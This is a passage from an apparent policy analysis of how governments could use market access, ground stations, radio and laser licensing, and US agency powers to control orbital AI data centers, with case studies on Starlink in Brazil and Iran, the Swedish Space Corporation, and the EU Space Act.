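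Starlink had bank accounts, equipment and more than 200,000 customers in Brazil, so Brazil could penalize the company without acting against its satellites. It was also easy to check whether Starlink was blocking X as demanded, unlike a limit on AI training in orbit, because anyone with a Starlink connection could see whether X still loaded.

An orbital data center might be able to avoid this pressure. A ground station can typically reach a satellite 600 kilometers up from 1,000 to 1,750 kilometers away, depending on how close to the horizon the antenna can point, so if a small country refuses a site, one in a neighboring country may work nearly as well. Most buyers of computing also don't need a satellite dish, because results can come down in one country and travel to another by fiber-optic cable. A government that wanted to keep those results out would have to regulate the customers or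 the internet traffic rather than satellite service.

An operator that loses one country's permission loses its ground stations there and any service it delivers directly by satellite to customers in that country. Its satellites can still pass overhead and serve customers elsewhere. A refusal by the United States, India or the European Union would do more damage, because each has a large market and some American and European sites would be hard to replace. The operator still needs these permissions after launch, as the premise requires, because a fleet earns nothing unless its results reach the ground somewhere.

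### The comparison with port inspections

Shipping has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and many owners choose states with low fees and lax standards, known as flags of convenience. Von der Dunk (2012), in *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?*, notes that treaties have required a "genuine link" between ship and state since 1958, but that accidents involving ships under flags of convenience continued. He adds that when a ship enters a foreign port, the port state's authority over its territory usually overrides the flag state's authority.

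Port states use this authority where flag states have failed. *Port State Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert and Ringbom, 2016) calls this a "subsidiary regulatory and enforcement role." Inspectors board visiting ships, check certificates and equipment, and can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, more than two dozen maritime authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic share their inspection results and can jointly ban repeat offenders. An article on space debris from SLSA, a British law-and-society association, partly credits port inspections for the success of MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships.

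Rao and Szumilo cite two 2025 works, by Abuelenin and by Rieder and Wagner, that propose using market access and ground facilities in the same way. The reasoning is that a satellite's home state may regulate it badly and no international body can step in, but the operator still wants customers and sites in other countries. Those countries can demand that the operator's satellites meet a standard wherever they fly. The idea arose mainly in the debate over orbital debris. TechFreedom (2022), an American think tank, urged the United States to deny market access to operators that ignored international law and norms on debris.

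The comparison works less well for computing than for debris. Radar can show that an operator has left dead satellites in orbit, but it can't show which AI model a satellite is running, and inspectors can't board the satellite to check.

Ports also mostly enforce standards that governments have agreed in treaties, and no such treaty covers orbital computing. A country that set its own standard would be using access to its market to control conduct outside its territory. Kopela's *Port state jurisdiction extraterritoriality and protection of global commons* points out that port rules can have the same effect when they exceed international standards. WTO commitments further constrain the rules a country can set for satellite communications. A rule that applied equally to the country's own operators would be easier to defend.

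An orbital data center can send its output to the ground almost anywhere, unlike a tanker bound for Rotterdam, which has to enter that port. Port inspections became effective partly because neighboring states cooperated, so that a ship turned away from one port could not use the next. Using market access as leverage would need similar cooperation among the largest markets and the countries with the best ground-station sites.

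### The Swedish Space Corporation and China

A ground-station company can also deny service without any regulator acting. The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation (SSC) sells satellite operators time on its worldwide network of stations. Its Chinese customers had used a station near Dongara in Western Australia since at least 2011. The station helped China track its crewed spacecraft, most recently during the three-person Shenzhou 10 mission in June 2013. In 2016 the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a station for receiving satellite images at SSC's site near Kiruna, in the Swedish Arctic.

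Sweden's defense research agency warned in 2019 that the Chinese military might benefit from cooperation that looked civilian. In September 2020, the Swedish Space Corporation told Reuters that it would not renew its contracts to help operate Chinese satellites or accept new Chinese business. It cited the geopolitical situation and said it would concentrate on other markets. Chinese access ended as the existing contracts expired.

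Neither Sweden nor Australia had to revoke a license. SSC had a commercial reason to side with the United States, since NASA and other American agencies were also customers. But the Swedish government owned SSC, so the company's decision is hard to separate from state policy. The case suggests that a government worried about an orbital data center might get quicker results by talking to a ground-station company than by starting formal proceedings against the satellite operator.

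The effect on China was modest. The country had its own ground stations at home and abroad, ships that tracked spacecraft, and relay satellites that could pass signals to Chinese territory. In April 2021 it launched the core of its space station, and a crew arrived in June. A startup that rented all its ground-station time would be more vulnerable, though it could still switch to another provider unless several governments acted together.

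### Starlink in Iran

Iran never authorized Starlink, but people there have used it since 2022. When protests broke out that September, the United States eased its sanctions to allow Iranians more communications services, and activists began smuggling in terminals. Starlink had no gateway in Iran for the government to close, and its satellites could pass traffic by laser to gateways in other countries.

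Iran complained to the ITU, where the United States and Norway share responsibility for Starlink's filings. On October 27, 2023, the Radio Regulations Board asked both countries to take "immediate action to disable Starlink terminals" in Iran. De Selding reports in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran* that the Board considered the service a clear violation of international rules. Those rules allow a terminal to transmit only if the government of the country it is in has authorized it.

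De Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* reports that the American and Norwegian regulators told the ITU that SpaceX had not authorized the use of the terminals, and that the Iranian government might be using them. The regulators also claimed that Starlink could not locate its terminals in Iran, but the Board rejected that claim in March 2024, according to Space Intel Report. SpaceX later showed that it could find and disable terminals in a particular area. In October 2025, it said it had cut off more than 2,500 of them near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar.

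The dispute continued for years without a settlement. The ITU reports that the Board received new submissions from Iran and the United States in June 2024 (ITU, 2024) and from the United States and Norway in July 2025. According to the ITU, the Board noted "with grave concern" at one meeting that unauthorized terminals were still operating and that Norway had not replied. Iran said it had no equipment that could find all the terminals. The United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate under the ITU's constitution.

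Iran used its own police and military against Starlink. During its war with Israel in June 2025, the government cut most internet access, and Musk wrote that Starlink's beams were on. Iran then made using Starlink a crime. In January 2026, during new protests, it imposed another blackout, jammed satellite signals and searched for dishes. Outside groups estimated that the country had tens of thousands of terminals by then, and Starlink waived its fees for users there. The jamming made the service slow or unusable in some places but did not shut it down everywhere.

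Iran could prevent Starlink from opening an office, building a gateway or legally selling subscriptions, but it could not make the satellites stop transmitting. The governments that could have stopped the transmissions did not want to help Iran. Washington would probably have cooperated more with a friendly country that had a similar complaint. Starlink also had no legal business to lose in Iran, whereas it had one in Brazil.

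Smuggled terminals would be a poor basis for selling computing on a large scale, because a bank or hospital would be reluctant to depend on illegal equipment that the police might seize. The Iranian case is more relevant to individuals or small groups who want to reach an AI system that their government has banned. A terminal that connects directly to satellites could let them get around both local internet controls and the country's refusal to grant market access.

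### Europe's proposed rules and the American response

The European Union is trying to use access to its market to set terms for foreign operators. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would set rules on collisions, debris, cybersecurity and environmental effects for European operators and for foreign ones that serve European customers. Foreign operators would have to register with the EU and show that they met the rules. Under the Commission's draft, the rules would start to apply in 2030.

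Fines could reach 2 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $15 billion. That is far more than the FCC's maximum fine for a single continuing violation. The draft does not regulate AI training in orbit, but its obligations apply to operators that serve European customers, whether or not they have a radio station there. Operators would therefore find it harder to escape the rules by sending their data to ground stations elsewhere.

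The Commission could waive some requirements for operators from countries whose rules it judged equivalent. According to the FCC's notice, the United States asked for such a decision, and a later draft from Denmark, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, appeared to address some American concerns. The US government had objected that parts of the act seemed aimed at American companies because of their "size, prominence, and successful track record", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking Comment on U.S. Firms’ Access to Foreign Satellite Markets* (2026). In March 2026 the act was still a draft and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

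A second European proposal, the Digital Networks Act of January 2026, would create EU-wide rights to use satellite spectrum. An operator that relied on a foreign country's ITU filing would have to show that the country could resolve harmful interference and had "tools for immediate accountability in case of unlawful use". Given the American response to Iran's complaint, European officials might reasonably ask an operator relying on an American filing what tools the United States has.

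The FCC began its own review in March 2026, asking whether other countries still treated American satellites fairly. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, urged the agency in *Comments to the FCC Regarding Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026) to apply the ECO-SAT test to every foreign-licensed system, including those from WTO members. ICLE, a law and economics research center, criticized the EU Space Act as discriminatory but wanted the United States to keep prioritizing open access.

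On November 24, FCC chairman Carr announced a December vote on a reciprocity proposal. Under it, he said, foreign operators in the United States would face "the same types of restrictions" that their home countries impose on American ones (Neenan, *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing*, 2026). The vote was still pending on November 28, according to SatNews' *FCC Moves to Mirror Foreign Satellite Rules Ahead of December Vote* (2026). Approval would only open a round of public comment, so binding rules are unlikely before 2027.

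The proposal could make other governments more cautious about setting terms for American computing satellites. If the EU restricted Starmind's service in Europe, the FCC might restrict European operators in the United States. Europe has few computing satellites to retaliate against, but companies from France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain depend on access to the American market for their communications satellites. Those companies would have good reason to lobby their governments against strict rules for orbital data centers.

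## How laser links weaken control through radio licensing

Satellite operators need many of their permissions because their satellites transmit by radio. The companies behind the largest planned orbital data centers want to send nearly all their data by laser, which radio law generally does not cover. For now, that data reaches the ground by radio, usually through Starlink. If lasers carry it all the way to the ground, governments will need another legal basis for control.

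### Where radio law stops

The ITU's Radio Regulations define radio waves as electromagnetic waves "of frequencies arbitrarily lower than 3 000 GHz" that travel without an artificial guide such as a cable. The limit is a convention, since nothing physical changes there. Many satellite lasers use infrared light with a wavelength near 1,550 nanometers, or a frequency of about 193,000 GHz. That is more than 60 times the limit, so the ITU's rules on filing, coordination and harmful interference don't apply to them.

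Governments also have less reason to coordinate lasers, because laser beams are much narrower than radio beams. At a distance of 1,000 kilometers, a laser beam from a 10-centimeter telescope is roughly 20 meters wide, while a 20 GHz radio beam from a half-meter dish is more than 30 kilometers wide. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX told the FCC that its optical links "present no interference risk". That is nearly right for other communications links, but lasers could disturb telescopes. SpaceX also said it had begun working with NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Rubin Observatory to keep its lasers from disturbing scientific instruments.

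ITU members have considered extending the Radio Regulations to laser links. In 2002, at a conference in Marrakesh, they adopted Resolution 118, which lets World Radiocommunication Conferences revise the Regulations to cover frequencies above 3,000 GHz. The 2007 conference asked for studies of possible procedures for optical links through open air and space. The 2012 conference considered the results and left the Regulations unchanged. The ITU has also published technical recommendations on satellite links at optical frequencies, but these don't require anyone to file for those links. None of the specific agenda items for the 2027 conference concerns lasers.

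Most national radio laws use the same limit. Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act of 2006, Japan's Radio Act, the European Union's 2002 decision on radio spectrum and the FCC's rules all stop at 3,000 GHz. The US Communications Act sets no numerical limit, so the FCC could try to widen its own definition of radio. A court would probably be skeptical, because ordinary and technical usage both distinguish radio from light. Since 2024, federal courts have also been free to reject even an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. No major satellite regulator appears to issue spectrum licenses for laser links or to have proposed them.

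Telecommunications law can cover laser links that radio law does not. The ITU's constitution defines telecommunication to include "wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems", so states can use their right under it to cut off dangerous private telecommunications against lasers too. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 has a similar definition and lets the government authorize telecommunication networks. India could therefore license an optical ground station as part of a network without assigning it a frequency.

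### Starmind's route through Starlink

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model on a Starmind satellite. The question travels over the internet to a Starlink gateway, which sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite. Lasers then carry it between Starlink satellites and up to the Starmind satellite. The answer returns the same way. SpaceX wrote in its application, which the FCC quoted in its February notice, that Starlink would "transmit traffic to authorized earth stations on the ground".

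The two fleets would mostly fly at different heights. In January the FCC approved orbits between 340 and 485 kilometers for second-generation Starlink satellites. The Starmind layout SpaceX sent the FCC on May 29, 2026, runs from 550 to 1,002 kilometers. It puts about 200,000 satellites below 600 kilometers, where the March layout had none.

In the same letter, SpaceX called Starmind's own radio "cold backup only" and said that normally no satellites would be using it. A satellite whose laser failed would mainly use SpaceX's existing ground stations. SpaceX also wanted to be able to send some computing results by radio, such as answers for users from a satellite it was about to dispose of. The FCC's approval reportedly limits the radio to telemetry, tracking and command, which seems to rule that out.

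| Link | Medium | Radio permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Starmind satellite to Starlink satellite | Laser | None |
| Starlink satellite to Starlink satellite | Laser | None |
| Starlink satellite to gateway | Radio | Starlink's FCC license, and a ground-station license from the host country |
| Starlink satellite to a customer's dish | Radio | Starlink's FCC license, and market access and terminal authorization where the customer is |
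| Starmind satellite to ground in an emergency | Radio | Starmind's FCC license, and a ground-station license from the host country |

Starmind's everyday traffic therefore travels under Starlink's radio license. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) for second-generation Starlink covers 15,000 satellites and lets them communicate with "duly authorized gateway earth stations and user terminals". It sets conditions band by band. For example, the FCC let SpaceX exceed certain signal limits inside the United States, but SpaceX must return to them immediately if the agency finds harmful interference. Outside the country, the limits still apply unless the receiving country's government has authorized different ones.

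The FCC can affect Starmind's daily operation through Starlink's license in a way it can't through Starmind's own. Suspending all of Starlink would be far too disruptive, but the FCC could consider a license condition that barred Starlink from relaying data for particular computing satellites. This wouldn't affect ordinary internet customers, but it would have to survive a legal challenge because it would concern the source of the data rather than the radio signal carrying it.

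Other governments may have already admitted Starmind without deciding to. A country that has licensed Starlink's gateways as part of an internet service could start receiving answers computed in orbit through the same antennas, without its regulator reviewing a new application. Whether the existing license allows this depends on its wording. A regulator that wants to control this could require separate approval for orbital computing, or ask SpaceX at license renewal what the gateway will carry.

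Relying less on radio also gave SpaceX an argument for lighter license terms. In its *Waiver Requests* (2026), filed with the Starmind application, SpaceX said that a bond and deployment deadlines would bring no public benefit because it would use radio only for limited backup. Any operator that moves its data to lasers could make the same argument.

### Computing companies that rent a relay

SpaceX owns both ends of the laser link between Starmind and Starlink. Starcloud, which doesn't own both ends of its link, has also chosen Starlink lasers for its orbital data centers, the trade editor Carroll reported in May 2026. According to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, each Starcloud-3 satellite would carry two terminals. Each terminal can send up to 25 gigabits per second over 4,000 kilometers, and more over shorter distances.

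This arrangement gives SpaceX considerable power over a competitor, because SpaceX can raise prices, limit capacity or stop relaying the data. Starcloud could look for another supplier, since Kepler Communications also offers laser relay and Blue Origin plans to. But a satellite built only with Starlink's terminals probably could not switch after launch.

A government could use that dependence to cut off a particular computing satellite. The United States, for example, could order SpaceX to stop relaying the satellite's data, if it had the legal authority. SpaceX's shutdown of Starlink terminals near scam compounds in Myanmar suggests that a relay company can cut off selected users without closing its network. Such an order would be much less useful against Starmind, because SpaceX would be enforcing it against itself.

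Control through a relay company also depends on that company's home government. The United States can give orders to SpaceX as its home government, while Brazil or India can enforce their own orders to the company only within their territory. A Chinese computing fleet would presumably use Chinese relay satellites, over which the United States has no such authority.

### Lasers all the way to the ground

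An operator that sent its data to Earth by laser would need neither Starlink's radio gateways nor its own. Turyshev treats Starlink as proof that laser links between satellites work commercially, but does not assume that Starlink offers a laser service to the ground. Blue Origin plans to offer one through TeraWave. When it announced the network in January 2026, it promised up to 6 terabits per second by laser from satellites in medium orbits, along with slower radio links from low orbit.

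Experimental laser links from satellites to the ground have already reached useful speeds. In April 2023 TBIRD, a small laser terminal that MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for NASA, sent data from low orbit to a telescope in California at 200 gigabits per second. It later delivered 4.8 terabytes in a single pass of about five minutes. In January 2025 the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology reported sending data at 100 gigabits per second from one of its satellites to a ground station on a truck.

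These are peak rates on good passes. Turyshev explains that limited visibility, weather, scheduling and pointing losses all reduce the average rate a system can sustain. Thick cloud blocks the beam completely. NASA has used stations in both California and Hawaii for its laser relay experiments so that one can take over when the other is cloudy.

Suppose clouds block each laser ground station 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three stations, at least one would be clear 97.3 percent of the time, and with six, 99.93 percent. To make the weather nearly independent, the operator would have to put the stations far apart, often hundreds of kilometers. A reliable network therefore needs access to many places, which in most regions would be in more than one country.

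Safety rules apply to lasers that point up from the ground. In the United States, the operator of an outdoor laser notifies the FAA, which studies the risk to pilots and tells the operator whether it objects. Some stations use cameras or radar to detect aircraft and shut off the beam. The US military runs a Laser Clearinghouse, which checks whether a beam could damage a satellite and tells the operator when to keep the laser off. Pentagon programs must use the clearinghouse, while private companies generally take part voluntarily. These procedures can restrict when and where a beam operates, but they don't regulate the data it carries.

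Each site also needs land, electricity and a fiber-optic connection, all of which the state that controls the territory can regulate. That state can also inspect the building or order the company to shut it down. A station on a ship would fall under the authority of the ship's flag state and of any port it entered. Lasers may even increase some countries' leverage, because dry, high places with clear skies are valuable to an optical network. Chile, for example, could have more to bargain with than a cloudier country that now hosts a busy radio station.

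Unlike New Zealand's 2025 law on ground sites, the FCC's ground-station license covers only radio, so an American site that used only lasers would not need one. It would still have to follow the FAA's safety decisions, local building rules and ordinary federal law, but no agency would routinely ask which satellites it served.

### How little data has to cross the link

Limiting an orbital data center's connection to Earth gives a government leverage only if the computing depends on that connection. Training a language model takes a lot of computing but little communication with the ground.

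Suppose a developer wants to train a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that such models process. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, fewer than many models use, so assume that each token takes four. Assume also that each parameter takes two bytes, and that the link runs steadily with no capacity lost to overhead. The training text is then 15 trillion × 4 bytes, or 60 terabytes, and the finished model is 1 trillion × 2 bytes, or 2 terabytes. At eight bits per byte, the transfers would take this long:

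| Transfer | Size | 10 gigabits per second | 25 gigabits per second, one Starcloud-3 terminal | 200 gigabits per second, TBIRD's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text sent up | 60 terabytes | 13 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Finished model sent down | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 11 minutes | 80 seconds |

The operator wouldn't need a continuous connection. With only ten-minute passes at 10 gigabits per second, it could send up the text in 80 passes and send down the model in three.

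Turyshev's measure of communication intensity helps compare this traffic with the computing it supports. It divides the bits that cross between space and the ground by the energy the computers use:

communication intensity = bits transferred ÷ joules of computing energy

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations here. If the hardware performs 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, training uses 1.8 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 50 gigawatt-hours. The two transfers together therefore average about 2.8 bits per joule of training energy. A 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 satellite with one 25-gigabit terminal could exchange up to 125,000 bits per joule, about 45,000 times as much, if Starlink gave it that full rate to and from the ground.

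A fleet with 100 megawatts for computing would take about three weeks to train this model. Over that time, the transfers would average roughly 275 megabits per second, which some home internet connections reach.

The example leaves out several things that would increase the traffic. Images, audio and video take far more space than text, and developers run many experiments before a final training run. A saved copy of a partly trained model can be several times larger than the finished one, though the operator could keep those copies in orbit. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, it would need a tenth of the computing, and its traffic would be about 28 bits per joule, which is still very little.

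The calculation also leaves out traffic within the fleet. Satellites training one model together would have to exchange data constantly, so limited bandwidth between them could slow training, but a shortage of ground stations is unlikely to. Refusing to license a ground station would have little effect if the operator could use another one for a few hours. By the time a government ordered a relay company to stop transmitting a finished model, the model might already be on the ground.

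Serving text to users also takes little capacity, but it needs a connection that almost never fails. If a million people each received 100 tokens per second at four bytes per token, their answers would total 3.2 gigabits per second. Those users would expect answers within seconds at any time of day and would quickly notice an interruption, so the operator would need enough gateways to cover maintenance and bad weather. Long jobs that can run overnight with nobody waiting are closer to training.

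Control over links is therefore strongest for commercial services and weakest for training. This limits its value for compute governance, because a government worried about the most capable models may want to act during training, before a dangerous model exists. The control is still useful if orbital data centers mainly serve users, as most current plans and funding suggest.

### Whether control disappears or moves

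Radio regulators have no legal basis for controlling laser links. They still have some control over Starmind, because the FCC licenses Starmind's backup radio and Starlink's satellites, and other governments license the gateways in their territory. An operator that rented laser relay from Starlink would be in much the same position, except that it would also depend on SpaceX's willingness to carry its data.

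In the systems companies are planning now, laser links shift control to relay operators and to the countries where data comes down. Governments lose some control in the process, because a regulator that once dealt directly with the computing company may have to act through a relay company with its own commercial interests. The American government keeps the most leverage because SpaceX is American, although SpaceX would also be the hardest company to use that leverage against.

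If direct laser links to the ground become common, a country's control over them will depend more on whether it regulates ground sites generally or only their radios. Countries that regulate only radios can close that gap without waiting for the ITU. The United States could require a license for any site that exchanges data with spacecraft, whatever technology it uses, but Congress would probably have to create that license. Washington has spent a decade on proposals to close a related gap, the lack of a process for authorizing new kinds of space missions, and none has become law, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*.

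## Whether a license can carry conditions about AI

An American agency can put a condition in a license only if Congress has given it the power. No agency appears to have used a launch or satellite license to regulate AI, so nobody has tested how far the existing powers go. A future administration might want the operator of an orbital data center to report large training runs, refuse certain customers, and give inspectors access. The FAA could make a good case for inspections before launch, while security agreements and export rules offer a better basis for limiting customers. None of the space licenses gives much support for requiring training reports.

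### How courts would read the statutes

The main launch and satellite licensing statutes don't mention AI. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a judge would decide whether these statutes cover computing.

An agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the major questions doctrine, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. A general system that used radio licenses to supervise AI training would invite the same objection. A condition imposed on one satellite for a stated security reason would be easier to defend.

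Even after *Loper Bright*, if Congress has given an agency discretion, for example by letting it impose "necessary" requirements, courts are supposed to respect the agency's choices within the limits of the statute. The FAA and the FCC could both cite wording like this, so a lawsuit would mostly be about what those limits are.

Another possible objection is that the data centers are in space. In comments to the FCC on environmental law, TechFreedom (2025) argued that Congress says so explicitly when it wants a statute to apply in outer space, so a statute without such wording doesn't apply there. A 1990 amendment to patent law, for example, expressly covers inventions used on American spacecraft. The Supreme Court took a similar approach to Antarctica in *Smith v. United States* (1993), holding that people could not sue the government under a federal negligence law over an accident there.

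But in the same year the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied an environmental law to an American agency's plan to burn waste in Antarctica, because officials had made the decision in the United States. That case suggests that an AI rule would survive a legal challenge if it imposed duties on a company's staff on Earth, such as filing a report or turning away a customer, even if the processors are in orbit.

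### The FAA's security and foreign policy grounds

The launch statute lets the Transportation Secretary add license requirements necessary to protect national security or foreign policy interests. It also allows on-site checks that a launch matches its application, and lets the government place observers where workers attach a payload to its rocket. An inspector could therefore count a satellite's processors before launch and compare them with the manifest, but no comparable check exists once the satellite is in orbit.

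The case for going further is that the US government already treats AI as a security matter, restricting exports of advanced chips because it regards them as important to military power. If the Defense Department told the FAA that a particular satellite would do computing for a hostile military, refusing a license would fit the plain words of the statute, and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess a specific security finding.

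The FAA has also used payload review to assess a whole mission. In 2016 Moon Express, a Florida company, wanted to land a spacecraft on the Moon, an activity that no agency had clear authority to supervise. The company volunteered information and commitments beyond those the review usually required, and the FAA approved the payload after consulting other agencies. As with Momentus, the government obtained terms by negotiating with a company that needed a favorable decision.

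The FAA licenses launches and reentries and has no general authority over what a satellite does in between. Its license normally binds the rocket company, which may know nothing about the customer's AI models. A requirement to report training runs for five years after launch would be hard to present as a condition of the launch. According to Morgan Lewis, the FAA and the FCC confine their reviews to the interests Congress expressly assigned them. The FAA could probably block a satellite or negotiate over it in response to a specific threat, but it has little basis for a permanent reporting system.

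### The FCC's public-interest standard

Courts once read the FCC's duty to serve the public interest very broadly. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's rules on radio stations' contracts with networks and rejected the idea that it could only manage traffic on the airwaves. The Communications Act names national defense as one reason for creating the FCC. It also defines radio communication to include facilities and services "incidental" to a transmission, and a lawyer could argue that an orbital data center's processors are incidental to transmitting the answers they produce.

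The FCC's staff took a much narrower view in the *Order and Authorization* (2026) for Earendil-1, the sunlight-reflecting satellite. They wrote that the agency authorizes transmitters and receivers, and that its public-interest authority doesn't permit conditions on unrelated activities. They cited cases including *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), in which a federal appeals court struck down an FCC rule requiring digital televisions to recognize a code that limited the copying of programs. The court held that the agency's authority over a receiver didn't cover what the device did after receiving the broadcast. A processor in orbit likewise does its work after the satellite receives a question and before it transmits the answer.

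The "incidental" argument also looks weak for a satellite built to compute. Its transmitter serves the processors, and Starmind's is only a backup for lasers. Debris is easier to connect to radio. The FCC based its debris rules on how collisions could affect the cost and reliability of satellite communications, but training a model has no such effect.

Even a future commission that disagreed with the staff would have trouble acting quickly. The Earendil-1 order states that new obligations for a whole class of satellites should normally come from the commissioners after public comment, not through one company's license. In July the FCC (2026) announced new licensing rules with "bright-line criteria" for deciding when an application serves the public interest, which leaves less room for unusual demands. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Space-based Data Centers* describes a letter in which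 House Science Committee leaders from both parties questioned the FCC's authority even over space safety and traffic, which are much closer to its usual work than AI is.

A voluntary promise may offer a way around these limits. An FCC license normally requires the operator to keep the commitments it made while applying. Reflect Orbital had promised to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation to protect optical astronomy. The FCC said it had no power to regulate the company's mirror, but it treated that promise as binding under the license. An operator could similarly promise to report large training runs or let auditors examine its records, and the Defense Department might persuade it to by threatening to oppose the application. It is unclear whether a court would let the FCC enforce a promise on a subject outside its authority, but a company that planned to apply for more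 licenses would have reason to keep its promise.

### Remote-sensing licenses

The United States already licenses one type of satellite based on what it does. Under a 1992 law, a private company needs a license from the Commerce Department to operate a satellite that takes images of Earth, and Part 960 of the department's regulations sets out the detailed rules. The license covers the imaging system itself, so a company can't avoid it by sending its images down by laser instead of radio.

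An operator must protect national security, respect the country's international obligations, and give officials access to the system so they can check compliance. The department consults the Defense and State departments about these matters. For some satellites it can also issue a limited-operations directive, often called shutter control, which temporarily restricts what the operator may photograph or sell.

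Until 2020, the government could attach special restrictions to each license, and companies often didn't know what to expect. The Commerce Department then sorted satellites into tiers according to whether customers could get similar images elsewhere:

| Tier | Satellites | What the government can require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customers can get similar images from sources the department doesn't license, such as foreign companies | Standard conditions only |
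| 2 | Only other American-licensed systems offer similar images | Standard conditions and limited-operations directives |
| 3 | No one else offers similar images | The same as tier 2, plus special temporary conditions, normally for no more than three years |

In 2023 the department removed 39 of the temporary conditions it had put on tier 3 licenses, because an American restriction achieves little if a foreign company sells the same picture.

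A 1996 law on images of Israel uses the same test. It bars American companies from selling images more detailed than those routinely available from foreign commercial sources. For years, the limit was two meters, meaning each pixel had to cover at least a two-meter square of ground. The Commerce Department reduced it to 0.4 meters in 2020, after foreign companies began selling sharper images.

These rules are the best American precedent for regulating computing in orbit. Congress feared that private satellites would reveal military secrets, so it gave an agency the power to consider more than radio use and debris. Congress could write a similar law for orbital data centers that lets the government limit an operator's customers during a war and inspect its control center.

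But the tiers would work badly for computing. A processor in orbit can run the same model as one in Texas or Malaysia, so an orbital data center would usually belong in the equivalent of tier 1, where the government can impose the fewest conditions. Breaches would also be harder to detect, because an AI model's answers don't reveal where the developer trained it, whereas an image of a forbidden place is itself evidence of a breach once somebody sells it.

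### The 2026 halt in images of the Iran conflict

When the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, American companies stopped selling images of the region. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* says they did so "under pressure from" the US government. Planet, the imaging company working with Google on Project Suncatcher, first delayed releasing its images, then told customers in April that it would withhold them indefinitely at the government's request. The government appears to have requested the halt without issuing a limited-operations directive.

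The government had used its position as a customer before. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from the Ikonos satellite, which kept them off the market without a formal order. Asking or paying is quicker than issuing a directive and less likely to end in court. For tier 1 satellites, it may also be the only option, because the 2020 rules don't allow directives against them.

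A similar request to an orbital data center could work. SpaceX earns a great deal from military launches and communications, and Planet also sells to defense and intelligence agencies. A company with such customers has commercial reasons to stop serving a country during a war, whatever its license requires. The halt is weaker evidence for lasting regulation. It concerned one region and a conflict in which American forces were at risk, and the companies could comply by holding back a product. A request to report every large training run would have no obvious end date and could expose commercial secrets.

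*Space race or space divide*, an opinion article, draws a different lesson from the halt, that developing countries renting computing in orbit would risk losing access in a dispute with the satellite operator's government. That risk is real, and the power to cut off access could also let Washington stop a dangerous user. Other governments would have to trust Washington to use it only for good reasons.

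### Security agreements with foreign-owned companies

The FCC sometimes makes a license conditional on a security agreement between the company and Team Telecom, the security agencies that review foreign ownership. Besides controls on data storage and access, the terms might require the company to report security incidents and let officials visit its sites. If the company breaks the agreement, the agencies can ask the FCC to revoke the license.

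These agreements can also bind American companies. Google and Meta wanted to use a trans-Pacific undersea cable, part of which belonged to a company with a Chinese parent. They dropped a planned connection to Hong Kong that the security agencies opposed. In December 2021 they signed agreements that required them to regularly assess risks to sensitive data and to be able to restrict or stop traffic on the cable within 24 hours. The FCC then granted the license.

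Terms like these come close to what a government might want from an orbital data center. An agreement could bar certain customers, require American staff to control the satellites, and give auditors access to records on the ground. It could also require the operator to be able to shut out a user within hours. The FCC could justify these terms as protecting an American communications network from foreign interference, without claiming authority over AI.

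The review's purpose limits what the agencies can ask. They look for foreign influence, which they might find if a startup raised money from a Gulf investment fund or shared satellites with a Chinese partner. SpaceX and Blue Origin are American companies under American control, so neither is an obvious candidate for such concerns. A worry about an American company's own AI models would not fit easily into a process designed to stop foreign spying.

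### The missing license

No American agency has clear authority to approve new kinds of space activity, including orbital computing. The August 2025 executive order on commercial space directed the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize missions that existing rules don't clearly cover. That led to the voluntary certification process, which is still in its pilot stage.

Certification is voluntary, so it gives the government little leverage. If a certificate leads to faster decisions from the FAA, an operator that loses it would face some delay. The proposal's main purpose is to give companies predictable approval, and its presumption in favor of the applicant would make it harder for officials to add terms about AI.

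Congress has come close to creating a stronger process. In 2018 the House passed a bill that would have had the Commerce Department certify private space missions, but the Senate did not pass it. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed dividing the work between the Commerce and Transportation departments, and that plan failed too. Agencies disagreed about which should be in charge, and many companies feared that a new license would slow them down.

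Supporters of a new license can cite Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to authorize and supervise private activities in space, but a treaty duty doesn't automatically give a federal agency power over a company. The FAA's payload review covers treaty obligations, so the agency might refuse a payload because no one would supervise it. A refusal would put pressure on Congress, but it would be a drastic step against satellites that the FCC had just approved.

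The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy site, wants Congress to put a single regulator in charge of novel space activities. It also wants Congress to state that space operators must follow the rules for equivalent activities on the ground, except where those rules would be impractical to enforce in orbit. For AI, the second change might accomplish more than a new license, because any future rule for data centers would then cover orbital ones by default. It would add little while the United States has few AI rules for data centers on the ground.

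### Export controls on chips in orbit

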